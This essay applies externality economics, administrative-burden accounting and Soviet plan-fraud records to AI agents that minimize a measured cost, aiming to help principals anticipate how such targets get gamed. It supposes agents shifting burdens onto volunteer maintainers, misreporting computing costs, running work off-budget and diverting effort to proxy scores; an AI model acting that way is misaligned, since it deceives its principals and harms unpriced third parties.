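# Externalities and gamed cost targets as precedents for cost-minimizing AI agents

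## The problem of an agent that minimizes a measured cost

An externality is an effect of a decision on people who take no part in making it. In *Externalities*, Helbling (2017) gives the textbook case of a polluter who weighs direct costs and profits but leaves out the costs to others, such as higher health care bills and lost tourism. The polluter pays less than the full cost of production and so produces too much. Economists have studied this gap since Arthur Pigou, and it can arise wherever someone bases a decision on a cost figure that omits part of the cost.

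AI agents now make many such decisions. An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a language model, that carries out a task through a series of its own actions, such as running code, calling other models, sending messages and placing orders. Whoever assigns the task often wants it done as cheaply as possible, and has to judge the cost by some recorded figure, such as the computing bill. A plan with a smaller bill may use fewer resources, or it may use just as many or more and leave someone else to pay for them.

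The *principal* is the person or organization the agent acts for, a usage that *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) carries over from economics to AI. The *measured cost* is the cost that the principal records and tells the agent to minimize. An *external cost* is a real cost of the agent's actions that falls on someone else and is not included in the measured cost. An *unpriced party* is a person or group that bears an external cost without being paid or asked. *Cost shifting* means lowering the measured cost by moving the burden elsewhere, as when an agent stops checking its documents for errors and leaves the recipients to find them. *Misreporting* means lowering the recorded figure without changing any real cost, as when an agent keeps checking its documents but logs only half the computing time.

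In planned economies, public procurement and corporate cost-cutting, managers and contractors worked toward recorded cost figures for principals who saw only part of what they did. The records of these cases are relevant because an AI agent's principal is often in the same position. Korinek and Balwit argue that designing an AI agent's goals and giving a human agent incentives are fundamentally equivalent problems. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies to AI the economists' result that agents put too much of their effort into measurable tasks.

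### The objective

In symbols, the agent chooses a plan π so as to

minimize E[C(π)] subject to P(success | π) ≥ p

Here C is the measured cost, E[C(π)] is the average cost of plan π over the ways it might turn out, and p is the *success floor*, the lowest probability of completing the task that the principal allows. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), a survey of planning under uncertainty, credits Kushmerick, Hanks and Weld (1995) with this kind of floor, a rule that accepts any plan whose probability of reaching the goal exceeds a threshold. According to the survey, the rule is useful because the plan most likely to succeed may be infinitely long when the planner cannot fully observe the state of the world.

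Si, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents*, trained language-model agents on a version of this objective. In each of up to four rounds, a small, cheap model answers a question, and a large, expensive one judges the reasoning and offers its own answer. A policy trained to minimize expected model fees then accepts one of the two answers or orders another round. The constraint is that, with probability at least 1 − α, the set of answers the policy keeps includes the right one if any sequence of its choices could have produced it. This is slightly weaker than requiring a single answer to be right with that probability. With α set to 0.1 and 0.2, for minimum probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the method cut costs by up to 30 percent compared with other cost-aware methods on two question-answering benchmarks, without losing reliability.

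The measured cost in that experiment is money paid to model providers, so it excludes burdens on other people. The omission hardly matters for a program that answers quiz questions, since it has few ways to burden anyone else, but an agent with an email account and a company credit card has many.

Broader accounts of cost exist, but they mostly add more costs that fall on the same people. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the objective as "min TC s.t. Y ≥ Z", which means minimizing total cost while keeping the quality of the answer, Y, at or above a required level, Z. Total cost is P<sub>k</sub>K + P<sub>m</sub>M + wL, the sum of computing hardware, tokens (the small units of text by which providers bill) and the user's own time, each multiplied by its price. The survey includes congestion and environmental costs only when it moves from single agents to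 whole markets of agents. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the cost of running one agent in much finer detail, with separate charges for model calls, text traffic, memory operations and verification at a given target probability of failure. These are all costs of execution, and they exclude costs to outsiders, such as a stranger's lost time.

Designers still have two good reasons to like the objective, and one is the saving. Weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, grew from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026, according to He and colleagues.

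The other reason is that a floor limits how much the agent does. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an article on AI alignment, describes a very capable AI with the task of painting at least one car pink. If the AI maximizes the probability of success, it prefers 0.9999 to 0.999 and can always do more to make sure, up to using every resource within reach. With a floor of 0.95, it can stop once success is that likely. *SatisfIA*, a research project on agents that do not maximize, gives a more everyday example in which a butler should make 100–150 ml of tea, at 70–80°C, within ten minutes and for at most $1, and succeed at least 95 percent of the time.

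But the tea order *caps* the cost, whereas the objective above minimizes it. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) likewise requires only that the expected value of each quantity fall within an acceptable range, because agents that push a badly specified quantity to its extreme often take extreme or nonsensical actions to do so. An agent that minimizes cost subject to a floor on success doesn't maximize success, but it still pushes cost as low as it can. Arbital similarly argues that an agent that minimizes its impact on the world would try to drive that impact as close to zero as possible, which has its own pathologies. It also warns that the way for an agent to do a job with the least effort may be to build a second, less restrained optimizer and hand the job over.

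Commenters on *Defining a limited satisficer*, a forum post about AIs that reach a goal with little effort and little disturbance, discussed the hope that a plan that takes little effort will also be harmless. One wrote the aim as "min n(x) s.t. u(x)>u_0", where u is how good a solution is and n measures effort *and negative externalities*. To light a room properly, such an agent would try the curtains long before it launched a satellite to block the sun. Another commenter pointed out that the discussion tacitly assumed that interfering with the outside world takes effort. I think the hope depends mostly on that assumption. Minimizing n protects other people by construction if n includes externalities, but if n is only a computing bill, it protects them only to the extent that harming them would raise the bill.

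### Three plans

Suppose an agent's task is to get a change accepted into a software project that volunteers maintain. Under plan A, the agent tests its change thoroughly before submitting it. Under plan B, it submits one half-tested version after another and lets the volunteers find the faults. Under plan C, it submits a single quick version, which the volunteers reject more often.

| Plan | Probability of success | Measured cost | External cost | Total cost |
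|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 100 | 5 | 105 |
| B | 0.96 | 70 | 60 | 130 |
| C | 0.90 | 40 | 10 | 50 |

With a floor of 0.95, plan C drops out and the agent picks B, which has the lower measured cost of the remaining two. B's measured cost is 30 lower than A's, but its external cost is 55 higher. The agent's objective gives the external cost no weight, so the agent would still pick B if that cost were 600. It doesn't need to be lazy or bear the volunteers any ill will to make this choice. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) describes the human version of the problem, moral hazard, in which people work less hard on someone else's project than on their own.

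With a floor of 0.90, the agent would pick plan C, for a total of 50. Raising the floor to 0.95 seems cautious but increases the external cost from 10 to 60. Raising it to 0.97 leaves only plan A and reduces the external cost to 5. Neither a strict floor nor a lax one reliably protects the unpriced parties, because the agent picks the plan with the lowest measured cost among those that meet the floor.

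This does not make C the best plan, since it fails one time in ten. If success is worth V, plan A is better than C overall when 0.07V exceeds A's extra total cost of 55, that is, when V is above roughly 786. Plan B is worse than A at any V, because it costs more in total and succeeds less often. Yet a principal who counts only the measured cost does best with B whenever V is between 500 and 3,000. A badly chosen floor therefore does not fully explain B, since over that range the principal benefits from B at the volunteers' expense.

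Misreporting would look the same in the accounts. An agent could carry out plan A and log a cost of 70, but the true total would still be 105. A real improvement, such as a plan with a measured cost of 70 and an external cost of 5, would also be recorded as 70.

### Where a shifted cost lands

The volunteers in the example have real counterparts in open-source software, where contributors propose changes through pull requests and a maintainer has to review them before the project accepts them. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) gathers research on how AI-written pull requests can push the work of validation onto reviewers and maintainers. It cites an analysis of 1,154 Reddit and Hacker News posts about low-quality AI content, in which friction in review was one of three main themes. Such posts show who is complaining but don't measure the hours lost. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified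 AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) notes that maintainers already faced stress and a risk of burnout, and that delays in review also keep other contributors waiting.

Agents that buy things affect more parties. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that reorders supplies because of a vendor's misleading page. Its orders affect the vendor, a rival, the manufacturer and, if the product matters for safety, the workers who depend on it. The danger to the workers is an external cost in the sense used here because nothing offsets it, but the rival's lost sale is not, because it is largely the vendor's gain. The same work also describes how agents can make errors on a larger scale than clerks. A clerk who misreads a page places one bad order, while an agent may place forty before anyone checks.

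An agent can also shift a cost back onto its principal by harming an interest that the measure leaves out. This is not strictly an external cost, since it falls on nobody else, but the agent has the same reason to cause it. Korinek and Balwit distinguish the two cases by whose goals an AI system fails to meet. In one of their examples, a developer who wants hiring software free of racial bias removes race from the data, but the system infers it from names and addresses, which defeats the developer's own aim. In another, a recommendation system raises engagement as its operator wanted, but the resulting polarization harms society.

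Coding agents are a more ordinary example. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) compares software projects that adopted autonomous agents as their first AI tool with projects that already used AI-assisted code editors. The first group gained speed and the second gained very little, but signs of hard-to-maintain code increased by a comparable amount in both, which a manager who tracked only speed would have missed.

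The same action can harm both the principal and outsiders. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents divert computing capacity from useful work to earning a "proxy score", for example by passing an evaluation without solving the intended problem. This diversion reduces the owner's output and raises the probability of a loss common to all firms, a probability that each investor in AI capacity takes as given. The model is stylised, and at the central parameter values, which Pinter obtained by asking frontier AI models, the common risk adds little to diversion.

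Other costs fall later, on the principal or on someone else. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026), Pan, Zhang and colleagues isolated one such cost with a paired experiment. They built 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents attempted each later task twice, once starting from the human developers' earlier changes and once from their own. Across 1,996 pairs, the agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own changes. The gap was 14.0 points when all the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass.

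Most of the damage came from failures that the agents had left behind. Two-thirds of the agent-made starting points already failed earlier tests, and only 1.9 percent of the tasks begun from those ended with every test passing. Where the inherited code passed all earlier tests and the next task was not already solved, the disadvantage disappeared (+2.7 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.5 to +6.1). This result is a little at odds with the worry about complex code, but the two findings may be compatible. Pan and colleagues measured the effect on later agents over short sequences of mostly small changes, and the effect could be worse for human readers or over longer histories. The agents were also trying to complete tasks, not to limit spending, so the experiment shows that they left problems for later work but not how much a cost target would add to those problems.

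The people who later bear the costs may have no connection with the task. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the environmental costs of training and running AI models among those that AI firms shift onto the public and future generations.

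## Finding who bears the costs the measure leaves out

A principal who sets a cost target first and looks for injured parties later will mostly find the ones who complain, such as open-source maintainers who write blog posts. Someone who gives up halfway through a form rarely tells anyone. Before the agent starts, it is therefore worth listing the parties whose costs the target omits, and the easiest place to begin is with whatever the agent will use without paying for it.

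The principal writes down everything the plan needs in order to succeed, then crosses out whatever the agent will buy at a price the seller accepts. Every remaining item has a supplier, even if nobody sends a bill, just as someone bore the cost of the land and water that Soviet planners left unpriced. For an AI agent, most of the free inputs are of five kinds:

- Other people's time. Who reads, corrects or answers what the agent sends?
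- Shared resources. Who else uses the queue or the test machines, and what happens to them when these are full?
- Attention. Whom does the agent interrupt, even if they then do nothing about it?
- Trust. Whose good faith does the plan rely on, and who will find it harder to get a hearing afterwards?
- Risk. Who pays if the unlikely thing happens?

The trace should go at least one step past the first supplier. If a reviewer spends an hour on the agent's work, someone else's work waits an hour, and that person belongs on the list too. The trace can stop once the next loss is too small to affect the choice of plan.

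### Real costs and transfers

Some of the losses found this way do not count as external costs, because Laffont (2018) limits externalities to effects on others "which do not work through the price system".

Suppose an agent rents so much computing that the hourly price rises from $2.00 to $2.10. Another customer, who rents 10,000 hours a month, now pays the provider $1,000 more. The customer has reason to complain, but the provider gains what the customer loses, so the $1,000 is a transfer rather than an external cost. Now suppose the agent runs its jobs on free test machines that a software project shares, and 20 developers each lose half an hour waiting. At $60 an hour, they lose $600 of working time. Nobody receives that $600, so it is an external cost, even though it is smaller than the transfer.

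The line is not perfectly sharp. The economist Pierre Lemieux, a critic of the concept of externalities, mentions in a comment on his own Econlib post that Laffont argues for counting some price effects as well. A principal may also care about a transfer because it is unfair, and can record it in a separate column to keep it out of the total.

According to Lemieux's longer article for the Cato Institute, most economists also require an externality to be incidental, so painting a house orange to annoy the neighbors would not count. That condition fits cost shifting poorly, because a plan that deliberately relies on volunteers to find the agent's mistakes takes as much of their time as one that does so by accident.

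### Worse off than what?

A cost is a loss compared with some baseline, and changing the baseline can change who counts as the injured party. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that externalities are reciprocal, since no damage occurs unless someone is there to suffer it. Lemieux illustrates this with a paper mill upstream of a hotel. The hotel earns $5 million a year on a clean river and $2 million on a dirty one, and the mill earns $1 million. If the hotel has the right to the water, the mill's discharge costs the hotel $3 million. If the mill has the right, keeping the river clean would cost the mill its $1 million. In either case, the two businesses together earn $5 million with a clean river and $3 million with a dirty one, so the right determines who owes whom but doesn't change which outcome is worth more.

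Who bears a cost also depends on timing. If airport noise takes $40,000 off the price of a nearby house, the person who owned it when the airport opened loses $40,000, but a later buyer loses nothing, having paid less for the house. The economists Donald Boudreaux and Roger Meiners, whose argument Lemieux adopts, conclude that no externality occurs where nobody's legitimate expectations are upset. A commenter on the Econlib post replied that it is still worth asking whether the source of a nuisance or its neighbor can reduce the harm more cheaply, whoever came first.

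People who buy a house near a known nuisance are compensated by a lower price. A person who starts maintaining an open-source project today, knowing that machine-made submissions will arrive, is still an unpriced party, because a volunteer has no wage or purchase price that could adjust to compensate for the burden. An expected cost should come off the list only if someone can point to the payment or discount that covers it.

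### The dispute over scope

Lemieux mainly objects that the concept of an externality has no natural limit. The welfare economist E. J. Mishan accepted that merely being aware of what is happening to other people can create one. On that view, a cross on a Christian's lawn harms the atheist next door, and anyone's disapproval of anything becomes a cost. Lemieux also doubts that anyone can measure these costs well. Two serious studies of the 2010 BP oil spill put the loss to vacationers at $661 million and at $17.2 billion. He also cites Carl Dahlman's argument that if the parties have not struck a bargain, the bargain must cost more than it is worth, so the harm is already at its best level. That conclusion seems too quick, because getting a million households to negotiate with a factory could be expensive even if fitting a filter were cheap.

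The opposite criticism is that economists treat a normal feature of markets as an exception. In *Is Climate Change an Externality?*, the law professor Condon discusses Alyssa Battistoni's book *Free Gifts*, which argues that market outcomes always reflect unequal power and can never be assumed to be optimal. Condon adds that courts treated pollution as a wrong long before Pigou, based on who owed what to whom, and that the US Clean Air Act of 1970 aimed to protect health, not to find an efficient level of pollution. She also warns against treating the cost of prevention as fixed. Cleaner cars looked ruinously expensive until the threat of closure pushed manufacturers to invent the catalytic converter.

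Lemieux and Condon agree on a point that matters for drawing up a list. Both think that calling something an externality does not by itself settle who is entitled to what. Lemieux would leave that to property rights and settled expectations, and Condon to law and democratic control. A principal has to make the same judgment and might as well write it down. It is sensible to leave out mere disapproval and include lost time, money, health and safety, even where the practice is common and prevention looks expensive. Most burdens that agents put on outsiders are less debatable than the lawn cross.

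### Saving staff time with a longer form

Government offices have long been able to shift costs in this way by requiring people to fill out forms. Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan's 2018 book *Administrative Burden* divides these costs into learning about a program, complying with its rules, and the stress and stigma of dealing with it.

Suppose an office handles 100,000 benefit applications a year, and its clerks spend 15 minutes on each looking up the applicant's earnings. To save that time, the office lengthens the form and has applicants find the records themselves, which takes each of them 90 minutes. Some make mistakes, and the office turns down 5,000 people who qualify. Each person turned down spends six hours on an appeal, and a separate hearings department spends two hours on it.

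Staff time costs $50 an hour. The applicants' time could be valued at about $46 an hour, the rate implied by the Tax Foundation's figures for the US individual income tax return (2.129 billion hours, worth $98.3 billion).

| Change | Who bears it | Hours a year | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks stop looking up earnings | The office | −25,000 | −$1.25 million |
| Longer form | All applicants | +150,000 | +$6.90 million |
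| Appeals, applicants' time | 5,000 eligible people | +30,000 | +$1.38 million |
| Appeals, staff time | The hearings department | +10,000 | +$0.50 million |

The office reports a saving of $1.25 million, while the total cost rises by $7.53 million. People who apply for benefits may earn less than the average taxpayer, so $46 an hour may be too high. But the longer form still raises the total cost unless their time is worth less than about $4.17 an hour. The table also leaves out harm from the wait itself, for example to a family that puts off medical care until the appeal is over.

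Suppose another 2,000 eligible people give up on a benefit worth $3,000 a year. The public budget keeps the $6 million they lose each year, so in money terms the loss is a transfer and stays out of the table. It goes in the separate column because these people had a legal right to the money. This entry needs the closest watch if the measured cost includes benefit payments, because an agent could then lower that cost by making people give up. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cites an estimate that eligible Americans leave more than $140 billion in federal benefits unclaimed each year, partly because of administrative burdens.

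In the United States, the Paperwork Reduction Act requires federal agencies to estimate the burden of each form. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public* defines that burden as the "total time, effort, or financial resources" people spend to provide information to an agency, including time spent reading the instructions. The total for fiscal 2023 was 10.503 billion hours, according to the White House Office of Management and Budget's *FY 2023 Paperwork Burden Accounting* (2024). The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (2026) still relies on that official report. A newer tally by the National Taxpayers Union Foundation (2026) comes to 11.4 billion hours, 61 percent of it for the IRS.

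These accounts have gaps that a list for an AI agent could repeat. The legal definition covers only providing information, so it leaves out the months people spend waiting for a decision and the losses of those who give up. The accounts also list time and money separately. The Tax Foundation lists 2.18 billion hours and an out-of-pocket cost of $0 for the form on which brokers report sales, so a manager who read only the money column would think the form was free. The recorded total can also fall without people doing less paperwork. In fiscal 2023, OMB subtracted 77 million hours under a heading that combines discontinued forms with forms whose approval had lapsed, and people may still be filling in the lapsed ones.

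The simplest check is to ask the people who do the work. The GAO suggested that Congress more explicitly require agencies to consult the people who would fill in each form, in addition to publishing a notice in the government's official journal. As of February 2026, Congress had not passed such a law.

### Volunteers who sort machine-made submissions

In open-source software, unlike in the case of the applicant and the office, the sender automates the work and the recipients do theirs by hand. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, describes this at Apache DataFusion, a database project he helps maintain. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours, and some accounts had submitted more than 500. The inputs these senders treated as free, including the maintainers' time, are easy to trace.

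| Free input | Who supplies it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Review time and attention | Maintainers | Open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October |
| Test machines | Everyone whose tests share the same capacity | On some days tests took more than seven hours to start |
| Trust | Newcomers who did the work themselves | A pull request no longer shows that its author made an effort |
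| Risk | People who use the software | Some maintainers seem to approve changes on a coding agent's word alone |

The test machines show why an input can look free for years. Capacity had been effectively unlimited. No job waited more than a minute or two, so adding one more delayed nobody. Once a queue forms, each job delays all the jobs behind it. On a single machine, a ten-minute test with 40 jobs waiting behind it adds 400 minutes of delay in total. DataFusion's maintainers moved the tests onto the contributors' own accounts, and the time to run tests on the main project fell back to minutes.

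Lamb thinks most of the senders mean well, and nothing in his account suggests that anyone told an agent to minimize a cost. Their submissions still burden reviewers, as plan B did. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) calls this pattern a tragedy of the commons, with reviewers' time as the shared resource.

It is harder to tell how common the problem is. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* searched 10,000 popular projects and found 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop. They came from only 76 projects, and two of those accounted for 42 percent. The total is surely an undercount, because the search depended on words such as "slop" in a title or label. It would have missed DataFusion's label for suspect senders, "Prolific Author".

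Good submissions can be a burden too. At curl, a data-transfer tool with perhaps 30 billion installations, fewer than one in twenty security reports was real in 2025, and the project stopped paying for reports in January 2026. Stenberg later wrote in *The pressure* that the reports were better than ever but were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, and that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time. He refuses to call these reports slop, and in *ignore the slop* (2026) he explains that maintainers cannot in good faith disregard real vulnerabilities. Each report takes hours to days to assess, according to his slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026).

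An accurate report can benefit billions of users and still impose an external cost on a handful of maintainers. The list should include both. de Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, estimates that about 80 percent of the pull requests he receives involve AI, and finds that the fixes are now mostly in the right area. The total effect of such contributions may well be positive, but the users' gain doesn't compensate the maintainers for their time. Senders can also prevent some of the external cost with little effort. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* asks them to spend a few extra minutes making their messages digestible.

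### Side effects as externalities

AI safety researchers came to this problem by studying accidents. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out five research problems, beginning with negative side effects. In their example, a robot has to move a box across a room, and its fastest route knocks over a vase. An objective that covers only the box gives no weight to anything else in the room, and no designer can list every object in advance.

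"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" considers a general penalty on an agent's impact as one remedy. If the penalty compared a room with its initial state, a robot working there would have a reason to stop other people from changing anything. The paper therefore suggests comparing the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, since an agent has no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. This shifts attention from how much the agent changes to whose interests it harms. The difference is large for an agent that works through text. A pull request can take up a maintainer's evening, but it changes almost nothing physically, so a penalty on physical change would be close to zero. A penalty on all change would discourage even a bug fix that strangers are glad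 to have.

To find who bears the costs, whoever sets the objective has to know something about other people's interests and claims, which a do-nothing baseline does not supply. For example, a customer-service agent might reduce its computing bill by leaving refund requests unanswered. This has no impact compared with doing nothing, but the saving comes at the expense of customers who don't get what they are entitled to.

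## Predicting how a cost target will be gamed

A list of unpriced parties shows where an agent could shift costs. The behavior of people who worked under similar orders can help predict which of those shifts it will make, and Soviet managers left the fullest record. From the end of the 1920s, planners told tens of thousands of factories and farms what to produce and what they could use to produce it. Managers' pay and careers depended on the figures they reported.

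### What a Soviet manager had to achieve

The CIA's *Management of the Soviet Industrial Enterprise* (1956) lists seven parts of a factory's annual plan, including one for output and one for production cost. The ministry set the output quota and the limits on materials, workers and wages. The state also fixed the prices of the factory's products and chose its customers. Within these limits, the manager had to reduce actual costs as far below planned costs as possible. The size of that gap, "provided product quality specifications are met", was one of the basic measures of success. Part of the profit went into a director's fund, which paid for workers' housing and bonuses.

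An AI agent's objective has nearly the same form, with the success floor in place of the floors on output and quality.

In practice, Soviet factory directors put the output quota first. *Forging Success* (Harrison 2010) cites Joseph Berliner's 1957 finding that a director who missed the monthly output plan by one percentage point lost a bonus usually worth 20 to 50 percent of basic salary. Most of the famous stories about Soviet factories are therefore about output. In the best known, a factory meets a target set in tons by making one gigantic nail. People usually trace this anecdote to a cartoon in the satirical magazine *Krokodil*. A cost target would instead push the factory to make thin nails from poor steel.

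Harrison (2002), in *Economic Growth and Slowdown*, calls Soviet production statistics a strong illustration of Goodhart's law, which holds that an indicator becomes distorted once someone uses it to control behavior. Whoever sets a cost target needs to know how the cost figure will become distorted, but the law predicts only that it will.

### Six ways to meet a cost target

Managers could respond to a cost target in at least six ways. Many of the documented cases come from output or delivery plans, which carried the largest bonuses, but most of these shortcuts would also lower a recorded cost.

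Costs are easiest to cut on work that nobody checks. In the last days of 1960, city leaders in Cheliabinsk accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished although they lacked floors, plastering, water supplies, drainage and heating. Some had no roofs. According to Harrison, repairs cost 16 million rubles for the housing the city added in 1958 and 11 million for the housing added in 1959. The target was a quantity of housing, but a builder with a cost target could save money by leaving out the same things, or by using cheaper materials where the specification doesn't cover materials. Soviet factories had quality-control departments, but these answered to the factory's own management. Arms factories were an exception, because the military sent its own inspectors.

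A manager can also lower the recorded cost per ruble of output by changing the product mix. Suppose a clothing factory makes 1,000 adult coats, which have a fixed price of 100 rubles and cost 70 to make, and 1,000 children's coats, which have a fixed price of 50 and cost 45. It spends 115,000 rubles to make goods worth 150,000, or 77 kopeks per ruble of output. If it switches to 1,300 adult coats and 400 children's coats, the output is still worth 150,000 rubles but costs only 109,000, or 73 kopeks per ruble. The recorded cost falls by 5 percent, although neither coat costs less to make and the factory produces 600 fewer children's coats. The Soviet economist Fedorenko (1967), in *Problems of Raising Efficiency*, warned that badly set prices could intensify the "struggle" between enterprises and planners over which products to make.

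The third response is to make this year's costs impossible to compare with last year's. A manager ordered to cut the cost of a pump by 5 percent may escape the order by altering the casing and calling the pump a new model, which has no earlier cost to compare with. New products also left room to inflate reported output values. *Prices, Planners, and Producers* explains that planners used the "unchanged prices of 1926/27" until 1950, but a machine designed in 1940 had no price from 1926. A CIA analysis of Soviet growth figures found that price increases entered the statistics as real growth when factories priced new products, especially in machinery, where products were complex and varied. In 1952 a furniture factory reported its output at provisional prices that were higher than the ones later confirmed. When the target is cost per ruble of output, a factory can improve its result by raising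 prices instead of cutting costs.

Managers can also put off upkeep so that the cost arrives after the figures are reported. A delivery target led to a dramatic case of running down an asset. In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wanted to raise meat deliveries from 8 million to more than 20 million tons within a few years. The province of Riazan led the campaign, and the first astonishing results came partly from the mass slaughter of livestock, including horses. Slaughtering an animal early raises this year's deliveries but shrinks next year's herd, much as skipping a repair lowers this year's costs but leaves a worn machine. Berliner (1992), in *Reconstructing the Soviet Planned Economy*, describes a more ordinary case, in which farms paid tractor drivers for plowing a piece of land and could not hold them to account if bad plowing led to a poor harvest.

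A fifth response is to pass the burden to customers who can't go elsewhere. In November 1960 officials in Ovruch, in Ukraine, gave local farms receipts for 2,000 tons of potatoes that were to stay in storage until spring. The state paid the farms 680,000 rubles. By spring the potatoes were gone, so the farms paid 1.4 million rubles, the retail value, to buy back potatoes they had never delivered. On paper, the farms had met their supply plan and the procurement office had bought and sold 2,000 tons at the planned margin. In fact, the farms lost 720,000 rubles, and the industrial workers in eastern Ukraine who were supposed to eat the potatoes went hungry. The workers had no other supplier and no say in whether the plan counted as fulfilled. In a planning-era essay since reprinted, the Hungarian economist György Péter (2014) proposed changing this by making buyers' judgments affect the finances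 of the enterprises that sold to them.

The last response is to falsify the accounts. In the cases closest to understating a cost, managers hid some of the inputs they used. A textile factory near Vladimir met its plan with equipment it wasn't supposed to have, a building-materials factory near Moscow hired extra workers, and a cotton farm in Uzbekistan grew part of its crop on undeclared land. The output was real, but hiding the inputs made productivity look higher than it was. An AI agent that ran part of its work on an account outside its budget would be doing the same thing.

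### What the fraud files show

Soviet officials used the word *pripiski*, or "add-ons", for fictional goods included in the report on the plan. Harrison studied this false reporting through two sets of records that were secret at the time. The first comes from the justice ministry and covers a crackdown that the government ordered in July 1946. Between that October and the following June, 160 trials took place, and summaries of 59 of them survive. The second comes from the Communist Party's control commission, which investigated misconduct by party members. Most managers were party members, and the commission's files contain 101 investigations of plan fraud between 1943 and 1962. Investigators found the complaint justified in 88 of them.

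The frauds were large. Where the files give a percentage, the shortfall that managers covered up averaged 25 percent of the plan in the trials and 22 percent in the party cases. The average loss was about 124,000 rubles in the trials and 1.7 million in the party cases, when the average monthly wage was between 570 and 1,000 rubles.

Earlier researchers who interviewed Soviet emigrants heard instead that everyone told small lies and only a fool told big ones. Both accounts can be true if small lies rarely reached the files. Harrison calculates that perhaps one minor fraud in a thousand did. The calculation assumes 17 minor offenses for every major one, a ratio taken from surveys of misconduct among scientists, so it mainly shows how many minor frauds could be missing from the files.

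Managers who lied also tended to claim just enough to meet the target. In the 16 party cases that include a figure, the lowest claim was exactly 100 percent of the plan and the median was 100.9 percent, even though the state paid generously for exceeding it. A manager who claimed 120 percent would have had to produce that much, or falsify it again, the next year.

Punishment could be severe. The courts convicted 242 of the 249 people prosecuted in the first four months of the crackdown and sentenced four to death. But in the party investigations, four in five cases ended with a transfer to another post or something milder, and investigators considered prosecution in only one in seven. Harrison found no relationship between the penalty and the size of the fraud.

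He gives several reasons for the leniency. Experienced managers were scarce, and the party didn't want to waste them. The rules were so numerous and strict that even loyal managers had to break some, so their superiors often couldn't tell whether a manager had broken a rule out of loyalty or self-interest. The plan might also be wrong, which nobody wanted to admit. And the superiors were often accomplices, since a local party chief looked good when local factories met their plans.

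A tank factory in Cheliabinsk reported on the last day of August 1943 that it had completed that month's plan, but it didn't finish until two weeks later. The provincial party leadership knew that the factory had fallen behind, and told the director to catch up quietly. On October 2 the factory claimed to have fulfilled 100.3 percent of its September plan, which it finished on October 15. In between, it won third prize in a national competition. The workers knew they hadn't earned the prize and began to grumble, which is probably how the scheme came to light.

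Some of these reasons apply poorly to AI agents. A principal can replace a dishonest agent far more easily than Stalin could replace a factory director. The complicity of superiors seems more likely to apply, because a department head who takes credit for a lower computing bill has little reason to ask where the savings came from.

Stronger incentives may lead to more gaming. Harrison cites a 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers survey in which 6.6 percent of firms that gave senior executives no performance-related pay had experienced accounting fraud in the past year, compared with 15.5 percent of firms where such pay made up more than half of executive pay. The two groups of firms may differ in other ways, so the survey doesn't prove that performance-related pay caused the fraud.

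Misreporting isn't always the worst outcome, though. In Riazan, officials counted the same meat several times as it passed between provinces, and counted future deliveries as if they had already happened. The fraud collapsed in a public scandal in 1961. Yet Harrison argues that consumers would have fared worse in the long run if the province had cheated less and slaughtered more. Similarly, if an agent can't meet a cost target honestly, and the principal makes the accounts tamper-proof without changing the target, the agent could meet it only by shifting real costs onto someone else. It would be better to check first that the target is achievable.

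### The ratchet effect

Soviet managers learned to hold back, because a good result one year meant a harder target the next. Economists call this tendency the *ratchet effect*.

A two-year example shows why a manager can gain by holding back. A product costs 100 rubles to make, and the manager has found a way to make it for 90, the lowest cost possible without harming anyone. The target for the first year is 100. Meeting a target earns the manager 10 points, and each ruble below it earns another point. The ministry sets the second year's target 5 rubles below the first year's actual cost.

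| Manager's choice | Year 1 cost | Year 1 points | Year 2 target | Year 2 cost | Year 2 points | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the whole saving | 90 | 20 | 85 | 90 | 0 | 20 |
| Hold half of it back | 95 | 15 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 25 |
| Reveal it, then shift 5 rubles of cost | 90 | 20 | 85 | 85 | 10 | 30 |

An honest manager who reveals the whole saving does worse than one who hides half of it, even though the bonus rewards every ruble saved. Hiding half wastes 5 rubles per product in the first year. The manager who does best reveals everything and then meets the otherwise impossible second target by shifting costs to someone else, for example by skipping an inspection that buyers rely on.

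The Marxist writer Tony Cliff described this effect in Soviet cost targets. If a factory proposed a technical improvement, planners wrote the expected saving into its next target and penalized the manager if the saving didn't appear. Cliff criticized the Soviet system, but he quoted one of its own officials, the secretary of the Moscow regional party committee, who complained that many managers were "clinging firmly to obsolete equipment." Soviet doctrine required planners to base norms on what the equipment could do rather than on past results, which would have weakened the ratchet. But according to the CIA, planners in many industries reportedly raised output goals by a fixed percentage every year.

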